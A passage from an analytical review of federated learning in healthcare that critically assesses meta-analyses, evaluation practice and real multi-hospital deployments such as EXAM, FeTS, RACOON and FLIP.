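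The table shows the share of comparisons that each side won. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a model flags, specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged patients who are sick.

| Measure | Pooled beat decentralised | Decentralised beat local |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 83% |
| Dice score | 78% | 72% |
| Precision | 63–69% | 86% |
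| Sensitivity | 63–69% | 71% |
| Specificity | 54% | 76% |
| AUROC | 51% | 82% |

Decentralised models outperformed local models in 71 to 86 per cent of comparisons, depending on the measure. They matched models trained on pooled data on AUROC but usually did worse on accuracy and Dice score.

A model can win most comparisons by a tiny margin, so the size of the differences matters too. Diniz and colleagues treated a score of 0.80 as the minimum for clinical use and sorted the comparisons by which models reached it. Their summary gives two ranges. Pooled training led by a median of 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure, and decentralised models led local ones by a median of 7.6 to 27 points. Side by side, these figures suggest that hospitals gain far more from federation than they give up. But the first range applies only where both models reached 0.80, and the second only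 where the local model fell short and the decentralised one did not. Comparisons under matching conditions look different:

| Median lead | Both models reached 0.80 | Only the better model reached 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over decentralised | 0.7 to 1.5 points | 16 points (sensitivity) |
| Decentralised over local | 1.9 points (accuracy) | 7.6 points (AUROC) to 27 points (sensitivity) |

When both models are good, the choice of training method matters little. The large gains over local training came from the 12 to 15 per cent of comparisons in which the local model was poor and the decentralised model was good. In up to 18 per cent of comparisons, the decentralised model was poor and the pooled model was good. The 0.80 threshold is a convenient cut-off, and the review acknowledges that the right threshold depends on the use. A screening test with a sensitivity of 0.80 misses one sick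 patient in five, which would be unacceptable for some diseases.

The 8,149 comparisons are spread very unevenly over the articles. The average is 51 per article, but a 2021 paper on Swarm Learning contributed 1,309 (16 per cent of the total) and a 2023 paper on COVID-19 scans contributed 572, while a study that trained a lung cancer model across three countries contributed one. Comparisons within one paper usually share data and code, so a thousand of them are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate studies. Diniz and colleagues checked this by removing the largest contributors, and the percentages generally moved by less than ten points. That is reassuring for the 83 per cent on accuracy, but less so for the 51 per cent on AUROC, where a shift of two points could change which approach is ahead. They did not test for publication bias, and researchers who propose a federated method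 have an obvious incentive to publish comparisons that favour it.

*Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* (Tahir, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies that predicted which patients would die. The studies covered 1.4 million patients, 87 per cent of whom came from one study. The combined AUROC was 0.81 for federated models (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85) and 0.82 for models trained on pooled data (0.77 to 0.86).

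The two figures are very close, but the nine studies behind them are weak. All nine tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data, and four were at high risk of bias. The results also varied widely, and roughly three-quarters of that variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average may not describe any one hospital well. Tahir and colleagues averaged the federated and pooled scores separately. Averaging the difference within each study would have given a more precise comparison, because both models in a study used data from the same patients.

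One of the nine studies also measured time. Federated training took about nine times as long as pooled training, and prediction took about 40 times as long. Tahir and colleagues consider the prediction delay negligible because staff would usually request predictions for one patient at a time.

### How AUROC can hide a failure at one hospital

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on the order of the scores. Staff usually act on a cut-off, for example by calling in everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Which patients meet the cut-off depends on the actual values of the scores.

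Suppose two hospitals each test a model on five sick and five healthy patients. Every patient at hospital B scores 0.1 lower than the matching patient at hospital A, perhaps because B uses a different scanner.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of sick patients | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55, 0.52 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.42 |
| Scores of healthy patients | 0.54, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.44, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
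| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sick patients found with a cut-off of 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Each hospital has 25 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the model ranks 24 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.96. Pooling all 20 patients gives 96 correct pairs out of 100, so the combined AUROC is also 0.96. These figures do not show that hospital B would miss two of its five sick patients. Lowering B's cut-off to 0.4 would fix the problem, but to know that, someone would first have to compare the model's scores with the outcomes of B's own patients.

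A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated at some hospitals. The cardiovascular review describes a federated model that predicted death within 30 days of a heart valve replacement, using a registry of 16 Dutch hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 from pooled training, but its calibration varied between hospitals left out of training. Doctors using it at some of these hospitals would have given patients misleading estimates of their risk.

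Diniz and colleagues suggest that poor calibration may also help explain why decentralised models matched pooled ones on AUROC but had lower accuracy, which depends on a cut-off. If so, adjusting the cut-off at each hospital could close some of the accuracy gap without further federated training.

### What multi-centre evaluation requires

A hospital considering a model needs several kinds of evidence. The first is results for each site, because an average can hide a poor result at one of them. The average also depends on how researchers weight the sites. Cyffers and colleagues weighted them equally. Sites in their skin dataset range from 439 to 12,413 images, so weighting by images would have made the largest site account for 53 per cent of the score. Reporting each site separately avoids this choice and lets a hospital compare the federated model with its own local one, as the German RACOON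 network did.

Researchers also need to test the model at hospitals that took no part in training (external validation), since it may have learned patterns specific to the hospitals that trained it. In one study of a heart muscle disease, included in the cardiovascular review, the federated model did better on this test than models trained at a single site, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 against 0.79 to 0.82.

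Results on old records may not hold for new patients, because equipment, treatments and record-keeping change. Testing on records from a later period checks for this. Two hospitals in Seoul tested an emergency triage model this way, and on one outcome local training did slightly better than federated training (AUROC 0.910 versus 0.896). Prospective testing goes further by running the model on current patients, whose records are often incomplete at the time of prediction. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of eye care, found little prospective validation in that field.

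Subgroup results show, for example, whether the model works equally well for women and men, or for different age and ethnic groups. A single hospital may have too few patients in a group to tell, but several hospitals can add up their counts without sharing records. If five hospitals each have eight sick patients over 85, and the model finds 6, 7, 5, 8 and 4 of them, the combined sensitivity is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Very small counts can identify individual patients, so the sites may have to withhold some of these figures.

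The cardiovascular review counted how many of its 22 studies made these checks.

| Check | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Test at hospitals left out of training, or on an independent group of patients | 6 |
| Test on patients from a later period | 1 |
| Report calibration | 2, and 1 in part |
| Formal analysis of subgroups | 0 |
| Complete plan for monitoring or updating the model after deployment | 0 |

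The review rated 18 of the 22 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of weaknesses in their analysis, such as limited calibration checks and too little external testing.

Garcia Santa Cruz, Shoshtarian Malak and colleagues argue in *From Data to Value* (2025) that federated models for medical imaging rarely reach routine use because they are evaluated too narrowly. They call the reliance on scores such as Dice and AUROC "metric myopia", and point out that a model may detect lung nodules with a high AUROC without improving diagnosis or saving anyone time. They want studies to measure costs, staff workload and patient-reported health. Kuo and colleagues also argue that research topics in federated learning don't match the concerns of the people who run such projects.

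The evidence behind this explanation is thin. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues compared current practice with the requirements of regulators and health systems in seven areas and found a severe gap in six, including external validation, fairness and the choice of measures. They called a gap severe if at least three studies mentioned it, so the rating reflects how often researchers raise a problem rather than how many projects it stopped. When they graded the reviews supporting each gap, they found four of good or moderate quality for regulation and traceability but none for the choice of measures, which is central to their argument. One person did the literature search. Their statement that fewer than 5 per cent of published federated imaging models have been tested prospectively or in real settings cites a 2021 paper on a privacy-preserving training method, which is a weak basis for a figure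 about the whole field.

### MedPerf and testing at many hospitals

A model can be tested at many hospitals without being trained at them. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) presents an open platform for federated evaluation. The organiser of a benchmark supplies a program that prepares the data, one or more reference models, and a program that calculates the scores. Each comes as a container, a package that runs the same way on any computer. Once an administrator has approved the benchmark, each hospital runs the containers on its own records.

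The organisers of the FeTS brain tumour challenge used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) presents the challenge as a fairer way to compare medical software. Pooling test scans from that many hospitals would have raised the same legal and practical problems as pooling scans for training.

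*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which proposes a different platform, notes that MedPerf cannot train federated models. It adds that the organisers of each benchmark write their own program for preparing data, so MedPerf has no complete, shared way of translating hospitals' records into a common format. Part of that work has to be repeated for each new benchmark. Each hospital also needs reliable answers to score the model against, which for tumour outlining means an expert has to mark the tumours on the hospital's own scans before the test can begin.

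## Models trained across real hospitals

Since 2020, several groups have trained models inside working hospitals, where they had to deal with the firewalls, ethics committees and untidy records that benchmark experiments leave out. The three best-known federations trained models to predict oxygen needs in COVID-19, outline brain tumours on scans, and screen emergency patients for COVID-19. The models did well on stored records, but their developers have reported no routine clinical use of any of them.

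### EXAM: predicting oxygen needs in COVID-19

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes EXAM, a model built to help emergency doctors judge which patients would soon need a ventilator. EXAM uses a patient's age and the first chest X-ray, vital signs and blood tests from the emergency department. It gives one risk score between 0 and 1 for the next 24 hours and another for the next 72. The training labels were 0 for breathing room air, 0.25 for low-flow oxygen, 0.5 for high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation, 0.75 for mechanical ventilation, and 1 for death.

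Twenty institutions on four continents contributed 16,148 cases to train EXAM, a federated model. The chip maker NVIDIA organised the study and supplied the software. The institutions joined between March and May 2020 and began preparing data in June. After 140 training runs, the team put the model online by the end of October. EXAM had the advantage of one coordinating company and a problem every hospital urgently wanted to solve.

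For the 24-hour prediction, a model trained at a single institution had an average AUROC of 0.795 on that institution's own test patients, but only 0.667 on the test patients of all the institutions. The global model scored 0.920, so a typical institution gained about 12 points over its own model. It would have done much worse using another institution's model.

Dayan and colleagues also tested EXAM at three hospitals that took no part in training, where it scored 0.944 at 24 hours and 0.924 at 72 hours. All three are in Massachusetts and share the Mass General Brigham group's ethics board with five of the training hospitals. EXAM also grew out of an earlier model developed at Mass General Brigham, and the team used that group's averages to rescale every site's measurements. These connections made the test easier, so the result is weaker evidence of how EXAM would perform at a new hospital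 in another country.

Another weakness is that the training labels record the oxygen doctors gave, which the team treated as the oxygen patients needed. Early in the pandemic, many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution, so the model may have learned to predict doctors' caution as well as how ill patients were.

When the paper appeared, no regulator had approved EXAM, and Dayan and colleagues restricted it to research. They planned to run it on current patients at Mass General Brigham and elsewhere. In September 2021, the NIHR Cambridge BRC, a British research centre that had contributed data from patients at Addenbrooke's Hospital, announced that it was preparing such studies with Mass General Brigham and Rhino Health, a company Dayan had co-founded. The headline, *World first for AI and machine learning to treat Covid patients worldwide*, could give the impression that doctors were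 already treating patients with EXAM, but its developers, who had trained it across real hospitals, were still planning to evaluate it in clinical practice.

### FeTS: outlining brain tumours

Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, affects about three people in 100,000, so no single hospital sees enough cases to train a reliable model. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to mark three regions on MRI scans: the actively enhancing tumour, the tumour core that surgeons aim to remove, and the whole tumour with the surrounding swelling, which matters for radiotherapy.

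The study is famous for its 71 sites and 6,314 patients, but not all of the sites trained the model on their own computers.

| What the sites did | Sites | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model on their own scans | 49 | 5,493 |
| Only tested the model | 6 | 590 |
| Had earlier contributed scans to a public dataset | 16 | 231 |

The public scans served as one extra participant in the federation. Each of the 49 training sites held out a fifth of its cases for testing.

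Pati and colleagues started from a model trained only on public scans. On the sites' held-out cases, it had Dice scores of 0.63 for the enhancing tumour, 0.62 for the core and 0.75 for the whole tumour. Federated training improved these scores by 27, 33 and 16 per cent respectively, though the abstract gives 23 per cent for the whole tumour. At the six test-only sites, the gains were 15, 27 and 16 per cent.

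These gains show the value of more data, since the starting model had seen only a couple of hundred cases, but not how the global model compares with what each hospital could have built alone. The closest comparison used the four largest sites, which had more than 200 cases each. Each site trained its own model from the same starting point, and the researchers combined the four models' predictions. On scans from hospitals outside the training group, the combined predictions did not differ significantly from the global model's. The four sites could have achieved this by sending one finished model each, without repeated rounds of training.

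Pati and colleagues point out that the four were specialist cancer centres with experienced laboratories, and that their models had already benefited from some of the variety in the public scans. Smaller hospitals might have done worse alone, but the study did not test this. Adding more sites also stopped helping at some point, as an interim model based on 2,471 cases from 35 sites was not significantly worse than the final one. Hand-drawn outlines of these tumours vary by about 20 per cent when the same expert repeats the work and by about 28 per cent between experts, which leaves little room for measurable improvement.

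Running the federation took a lot of work. The hospitals' information security officers interviewed the coordinators, who also taught every site to mark tumours the same way and tested each site's connection to the server. Even so, one site with 46 cases supplied faulty tumour outlines. The coordinators could not see the scans, and they noticed subtler outlining errors only after training, when they looked for sites with unusually low scores.

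The team released the final model publicly and described it as clinically deployable. That describes the model's potential, as the study itself only reached the real federation stage. Zenk and colleagues, a group that includes several FeTS researchers, wrote in 2025 that putting brain tumour models into real-life use was still an open challenge because the models perform poorly at hospitals they were not trained on. The software may have stayed in use longer than the model. In a survey of the training sites, 84 per cent said they meant to use the FeTS tool for other projects.

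### A COVID-19 test on low-cost computers

Both EXAM and FeTS relied on technical staff at each hospital. Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that requirement in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*. They sent each of four hospital groups in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) a Raspberry Pi, a small computer costing £45 to £85, with all the software already installed. Each group loaded a de-identified extract of its records and started the program.

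The model predicted whether an emergency patient had COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests that are usually ready within an hour. The Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth groups trained it on 130,941 patients, 1,772 of them with the disease. The researchers tested it on second-wave patients at Oxford, Portsmouth and a fourth group, Bedfordshire, which had not taken part in training. They tried a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and a small neural network. The table gives the AUROC on second-wave patients.

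| Model | Oxford, local | Oxford, federated | Portsmouth, local | Portsmouth, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.685 | 0.829 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network | 0.574 | 0.872 | 0.622 | 0.876 |

The federated neural network also did well at Bedfordshire, with an AUROC of 0.917. It identified 90 per cent of infected patients. Only 35 per cent of the patients it flagged had COVID-19, but 98 per cent of those it classed as negative did not have it, so it was better suited to ruling the disease out than to confirming it.

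The gains over local training look too large, especially for the neural network. Oxford had data on more than 69,000 patients, yet its local network did little better than chance and worse than the simpler model. One likely reason is that the local models were trained less. They seem to have had a single session of at most 50 passes through the data, while the federated network had up to 50 passes in each of 150 rounds and kept improving for 75 to 100 of them. Comparing the best federated model with the best local one still gives substantial gains of 19 points at Oxford and 14.5 at Portsmouth, but longer local training might have narrowed them further.

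The project also departed from strict federation at two sites. Oxford's device ran at the university rather than in the hospital. Bedfordshire's data extract went to the central server so that the researchers could check that testing there gave the same result as testing on the device.

When the study ended, the hospitals destroyed the memory cards that held their data. Soltan (2025) still called the work a pilot across four NHS trusts when announcing a talk in Oxford, *Scalable and low-cost federated learning in the NHS using micro-computing*. An earlier version of the test got closer to clinical use, with a pilot in emergency departments. The team had built that version by pooling records on a server in Oxford, with the same four hospital groups taking part. In this case, at least, federation wasn't needed to train the test, and it wasn't enough to bring the newer version to patients.

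Soltan and colleagues describe EXAM and FeTS as successful deployments, which is fair if deployment means training inside hospitals. On the scale used here, the NHS project also reached the real federation stage. Two of the three studies were about COVID-19, and demand for triage and screening tools fell as the emergency passed, so their models might have gone unused even if federation had posed no difficulty.

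### Which hospitals gain most

Small hospitals have the most to gain from a federation because they have the least data of their own. EXAM offers some support for this. According to the paper's supplement, the largest institution had 2,994 cases, the smallest had 24, and the four largest supplied 64 per cent of the total. At sites with little data, the global model beat the local one. It also beat models trained on larger datasets at five Boston-area sites, so the small hospitals could not have done as well by borrowing a big hospital's model. But the smallest institution kept back a fifth of its cases for testing, or about five patients, so the gain at any one small site is very uncertain.

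*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) measured the gains from federation across 21 Brazilian hospitals and 17,022 patients. Federation raised the AUROC by an average of 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The significant gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The study may have simulated federation while keeping the real boundaries between hospitals, but that would not much affect this comparison.

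Both results make sense if federation helps by making up for a shortage of data. A simple model has few parameters and can learn them from a modest number of patients, so extra data adds little. Extra data also adds little for a hospital that already has thousands of patients. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues combined both conditions by training a logistic regression on Danish and Norwegian registry data to predict which patients would die within a year of bowel cancer surgery.

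| Model | AUROC on Danish patients | AUROC on Norwegian patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 | 0.014 |
| Trained on Danish data | 0.806 | 0.791 | 0.015 |
| Trained on Norwegian data | 0.784 | 0.802 | 0.018 |

Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federation improves generalisability, because the federated model's scores differ least between the two countries. On AUROC, its advantage over the Danish model is 0.001, and Norway would have done slightly better with its own model. Federation has a clearer advantage on a second measure, based on precision and recall. The team ran the system on a local network segment, so the project falls between a simulated and a real federation. They name the lack of external validation and clinical implementation as the study's main limitations.

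Even large hospitals run short of data on rare diseases. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026), which concerns anal cancer, argues that the problem is growing as doctors divide common cancers by genetic profile. Each subtype has fewer patients, which makes it difficult or impossible to recruit enough of them for a trial.

### Projects under way in 2025 and 2026

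DataTools4Heart, a cardiology platform funded by the European Union, is the most advanced of the newer European projects. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported in September 2026 that seven hospitals were testing it on real clinical data in the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic and Romania. The platform converts records into a standard form, extracts information from doctors' notes in several languages and trains models across the hospitals.

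The DataTools4Heart team ran into problems with real records straight away. It changed its import tools to catch inconsistencies and coding errors earlier, and it is comparing several ways of handling missing values. The project's coordinator, Karim Lekadir of the University of Barcelona, said lessons from these initial tests would matter for the platform's performance at the other sites, which suggests that training had not yet begun everywhere and that the project is at an early stage of real federation. The European Society of Cardiology is helping to set the clinical requirements and judge whether the tools fit everyday practice, a question the three older projects left until after training.

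The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) announced its radiotherapy research in October in *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026), released through the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Radiotherapy planners need CT scans to calculate the dose, but MRI shows soft tissue more clearly. The KIT researchers trained models that generate an artificial CT image of the head and neck from other scans. This could spare patients some X-ray exposure and remove the error-prone step of aligning two sets of images. The researchers also tested whether someone could reconstruct a patient's images from the trained model.

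KIT presents the results as proof that clinics can train such models together and as a step towards clinical use. The project would be a real federation if the training ran inside the clinics' own systems. It has not been evaluated in clinical practice.

Canada is building the infrastructure for federated learning before the models. *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* (2026) describes the design of the Digital Health & Discovery Platform, led by the Terry Fox Research Institute. Each hospital runs its own node, and a central hub receives only summary information such as table names, record counts and date ranges. In a hypothetical example, a researcher in Vancouver could use the hub to find that hospitals in Montreal and Toronto hold suitable breast cancer records, but would need each hospital's approval before sending a model to them. In October 2026 the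 developers were still building the platform and testing its privacy protections with partners in preparation for a real federation.

The Cancer AI Alliance links four US cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Technology companies supply money and computing. The alliance announced its federated platform and first research projects in October 2025, which places it at the real federation stage.

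### Why query networks have grown larger

Some health networks have connected far more institutions without moving patient records. The best known are Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research community, and the European Health Data & Evidence Network (EHDEN). According to Peltonen and Chomutare, EHDEN has converted more than 210 data sources in 30 countries to a shared format. These networks mostly run statistical queries rather than train shared models.

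A query requires much less of a hospital than federated training does. If a researcher wants to know whether a drug causes bleeding, each site runs the same program on its own records and returns four numbers: how many patients took the drug, how many of them bled, how many did not take it, and how many of those bled. If the sites' totals are 50 bleeds among 2,000 patients on the drug and 45 among 3,000 others, the rates are 2.5 and 1.5 per cent. Staff can read four numbers before releasing them, but they cannot check a model update that way, and EXAM's sites sent updates over 200 rounds.

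Queries also depend on a common data model. Both networks use OMOP, which gives a diagnosis or a blood test the same code at every site. Converting a hospital's records is expensive, but the hospital does most of the work once and can then answer many questions. Federated learning projects often prepare data for a single model. EXAM avoided most of this preparation by choosing about 20 measurements that nearly every hospital records, and it worked well without careful harmonisation, but the next model would need new preparation. DataTools4Heart is trying to build a lasting shared format, which partly explains why it has spent so much effort on data quality.

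Peltonen and Chomutare attribute the success of OHDSI and EHDEN mainly to long-term investment in people, including courses, shared teaching materials, regular workshops and staff to maintain the common data model. Federated learning projects, by contrast, tend to have an end date. The Nordic-Baltic network's project ran from 2022 to 2025, and the NHS hospitals destroyed their memory cards after their study. A hospital that has trained its staff and converted its records has a reason to stay in a network after a study ends.

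This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The two kinds of network differ in output, data format, funding and training, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. The Danish-Norwegian project had its data in OMOP and still stopped short of clinical use, so a common data model is not enough by itself. The 210 data sources are converted databases, not all of which necessarily take part in any one study. Most importantly, a query network is done when it publishes an answer, but a federation that trains a model for patient care still has to get that model into a hospital's daily work. The success of OHDSI and EHDEN offers little guidance on that step.

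### Failures that go unreported

The published cases show that hospitals can train a model together on anything from an £85 computer to a dedicated workstation, and that doing so can help sites with little data. Pitsik and colleagues found 25 real deployments, but the success rate is unknown because we don't know how many were attempted. If there were 30 attempts, five in six succeeded and the main problem is that few hospitals try, which calls for more funding and recruitment. If there were 250, nine in ten failed, and the priority is to remove whatever made them fail.

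Hospitals that decline an invitation or withdraw early rarely appear in the final count of sites. FeTS shows part of the problem. Six of its sites expected to join late, so the researchers used their scans only to test the model on unseen hospitals. A project with less money or fewer sites might have had to wait for them or give up.

The people who report successes often have an interest in them. NVIDIA, whose software EXAM used, employed many of the study's authors, and FeTS ran on a platform that Intel helped develop. The reports from KIT and Canada came from the institutions doing the work. These interests don't make the results wrong, but such organisations have little reason to publicise their failures. Funders could supply some of the missing information because they know which projects they paid for, including those that never produced a model.

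## Fitting federated learning into hospital systems and clinical work

To benefit from federated learning, a hospital has to connect the training software to its image archive, patient records and network so that a model can learn from local data. It also has to get the finished model's output to the staff who treat patients. Teams that have trained models across real hospitals describe the first task in some detail but have written very little about the second.

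### RACOON's five phases

The fullest account of connecting federated learning to hospital systems comes from RACOON, the German radiology network. All 38 university hospitals received a server with software for writing structured reports and marking up images, along with Kaapana, an open-source platform for managing scans and training models on them. Six hospitals, in Berlin, Munich, Essen, Frankfurt, Cologne and Kiel, then trained a model together to outline three kinds of lung abnormality on CT scans: consolidation, where fluid or cells fill the lung tissue; ground-glass opacity, a fainter haze; and pleural effusion, fluid around the lung. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024) turns the experience into a guide for other teams and sorts the obstacles into five phases.

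In the organisation phase, the coordinators had to win over each hospital's management and find a radiologist and an IT specialist there with the time and interest to help. They offered these specialists scientific credit. They consider motivated staff at every site one of the main reasons the project worked. The hospitals also had to agree on one platform, a shared glossary, and a specification for the scans and their annotations.

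The legal phase required a separate contract with each hospital. The contracts let the platform's engineers support the hospital on site, and the partners agreed to treat model parameters as non-patient data, though whether they are is itself a legal question. Jacobs, Ehrengut and colleagues (2023) describe the network from the University of Leipzig's side in *Challenges in Implementing the Local Node Infrastructure*. They report that differences between data protection laws considerably slowed the agreement on sharing data.

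The third phase was infrastructure. Some hospitals restricted internet access so tightly that their servers could not download the platform. The team packaged the platform as a virtual machine, a simulated computer that staff could install offline, and Bujotzek and colleagues rate this as their most effective solution. The least effective was debugging by video call, which involved platform engineers, software suppliers and hospital IT staff because the engineers could not log in to the server and look for the fault themselves.

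Leipzig's experience shows why remote access is hard to get. A hospital can put the server in its central IT department or in the radiology department. Central IT already has backups, security and links to the image archive, but it may refuse outsiders administrative access, and in Leipzig its server rack had room for only one graphics processor. The department also ran different virtualisation software from what RACOON had planned for, so staff had to convert each virtual machine to another format. The conversion repeatedly went wrong and delayed updates. Jacobs and colleagues still recommend central IT, because a radiology department would have to build and maintain everything itself.

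During experiment preparation, the fourth phase, the team discovered that the hospitals had annotated their scans differently. Readers in Munich, Essen and Frankfurt drew the outlines by hand. Readers in Berlin, Cologne and Kiel corrected outlines that an existing model had drawn, and their annotations contained many more small, separate patches. Bujotzek and colleagues attribute the difference to a mistake in the first phase, when the specification was not detailed enough. Automated checks caught mismatched or corrupted files, but some bad data passed every check and was found only when the model performed poorly at a particular site and someone went through the scans by hand.

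The last phase was running the experiments. The server averaged the sites' models after each of 1,000 rounds, so a single site dropping out could stop the whole run. Early runs failed often until the team identified the causes, which included hospital IT departments' nightly backups of their virtual machines. Jacobs and colleagues, in Leipzig, list daily backups as a major benefit of putting the server in central IT. Saving the model at intervals let a failed run resume. Faster sites waited in every round for slower ones to finish.

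The guide is useful because its authors did the work themselves and distinguish their own insights from those in other papers. But their experience comes from one network in one country, with the support of a national programme, and all six sites were university hospitals. A small hospital without a research department would probably have got stuck earlier.

### What RACOON's hospitals gained

Bujotzek and colleagues compared the federated model with each hospital's local model and with an ensemble. The ensemble averages the predictions of the finished local models, so it needs no repeated rounds of training. The researchers also tried averaging the federated model's predictions with those of each hospital's local model. They ranked the methods on four measures at each site. The table shows the top-ranked method in each situation and its average Dice score.

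| Situation | Best-ranked model | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals with hand-drawn outlines | Federated plus local | 0.47 |
| Three hospitals with corrected outlines | Federated plus local | 0.41 |
| All six hospitals | Federated plus local | 0.44 |
| Hospital outside the federation, without its own model | Federated | 0.42 |
| Hospital outside the federation, with its own model | Federated plus local | 0.46 |

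Hospitals with weak local models gained the most. But scores between 0.4 and 0.5 are low, and a radiologist would have to redraw many of the outlines. The scores were low because the team used a low-resolution version of the model, did not tune it, and gave a zero to any abnormality the model missed completely. Bujotzek and colleagues describe the scores as comparable to those of other untuned models on the same task, and the project as a proof of concept.

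Adding hospitals did not reliably improve the model. The overlap score for all six hospitals was midway between the scores for the two groups of three, so merging the groups brought no visible gain. Bujotzek and colleagues also found that adding sites at random could make the model worse because the data became more varied. They suggest testing a site's data before admitting it, which could be awkward for a coordinator who has spent months persuading the hospital to join.

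The last row of the table weakens the case for joining a federation. A hospital that stayed out, took the model the others had trained and averaged it with its own would score 0.46, compared with 0.47 as a member, a difference well within the margin of error. Staying out would also spare it the contracts, failed runs and nights of waiting, although if every hospital did the same there would be no federated model to borrow. For a hospital outside the federation, the simple ensemble beat the federated model used alone. Bujotzek and colleagues conclude that the benefits of federated learning clearly justify the effort. Their rankings do support it as the most accurate option, but they give only the order of the methods, and the ensemble would have taken far less work.

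Researchers outside the network have also used the platform. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* used Kaapana to train on data from two academic centres and a trial sponsored by the drug company Roche.

### Getting through the firewall

Hospital IT departments are reluctant to let outside computers connect to their machines. Newer platforms avoid this by having the hospital's machine start every exchange. In FLIP, built by Garcia-Dias and colleagues, each hospital's machine regularly checks the central hub for approved work. CODA, the Québec network, sends everything through one channel that IT staff can audit, which made network permissions easier to obtain.

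The system in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* places a relay outside the firewalls, and both the hospitals and the central server connect to it. The paper presents this as a way for medical staff to join without involving the IT department. A security officer might well object, because an outgoing connection can still bring outside code into the hospital. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite an August 2026 warning about a component that several federated learning packages use. An attacker who took over the central server could have used the component to run programs on the hospitals' machines.

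In *FedMann*, Sommers, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used federated learning without a dedicated server. The US Veterans Affairs health system and Boston Medical Center each trained a small model and manually uploaded its parameters to a private online repository. One site averaged the parameters and uploaded the result for the next round. The model predicted which patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would not receive the treatment that guidelines recommend.

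This is practical for a model with 29 parameters but would not be for RACOON's 1,000 rounds. The federated model also brought Boston no gain, with an AUROC there of 0.68 against 0.70 for the local model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Boston had 261 patients and Veterans Affairs had 4,887, so Boston's parameters had only 5 per cent of the weight in the average.

### How FLIP finds patients and asks permission

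FLIP's developers wanted to avoid rebuilding the same connections for every project. They tested it with one site in the UK and one in Thailand, run by King's College London and Bangkok Dusit Medical Services, a hospital group. A project goes through these steps:

1. A researcher writes a database query that describes the patients needed, for example by diagnosis, age or type of scan. Each site runs the query on its own records, which it has already converted to the OMOP format, and returns only the number of matches.
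2. The researcher picks the sites and submits the project. At each site, an administrator decides in a meeting of the data access committee whether to take part. FLIP records the decision and blocks any job at a site that has not approved it.
3. Each approved site's machine copies the matching scans from the hospital's image archive, known as a PACS, into a local working store.
4. The researcher uploads the training program. FLIP scans it for vulnerabilities and sends it to the sites.
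5. After training, the researcher downloads the model, the scores and a log of the approvals and runs.

Comparing two counts from the first step can give someone away. If a query returns 12 patients, and the same query without one village returns 11, the difference describes one person. Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, address this in a similar platform by blurring the answers. By default, a site reports any count below 100 as zero. It rounds a larger count $c$ up to the next multiple of

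$$m(c) = 10^{\lfloor \log_{10} c \rfloor - 1},$$

so 347 becomes 350 and 4,812 becomes 4,900. The drawback is that a hospital with 80 patients who have a rare disease would appear to have none. Each hospital can lower the threshold, at some cost in privacy. FL-Net also requires three sites by default before training can start. Süwer and colleagues have tested it on public data, and a live test at ten hospitals in nine countries is still to come.

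During the UK–Thailand run, people with authority over FLIP's central hub could record an approval on a site's behalf. A version released on 29 September 2026 requires permission from the site itself and stores the approver's name. If a project names several sites and one has not authorised the approval, FLIP rejects the approval for all of them. The hub still chose the first people to hold this permission at each site, but a site can now revoke it.

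The two sites trained for 50 rounds in about 11 hours without losing a connection. A normal round took 12.4 minutes. The UK machine worked for about two of those minutes and spent the rest waiting for the slower processor in Thailand. The distance between the sites added little time because they trained only the model's last layer, so each update was tiny. Sending the full model to Thailand at the start took an extra 16 minutes, and doing so in every round could have more than doubled the training time.

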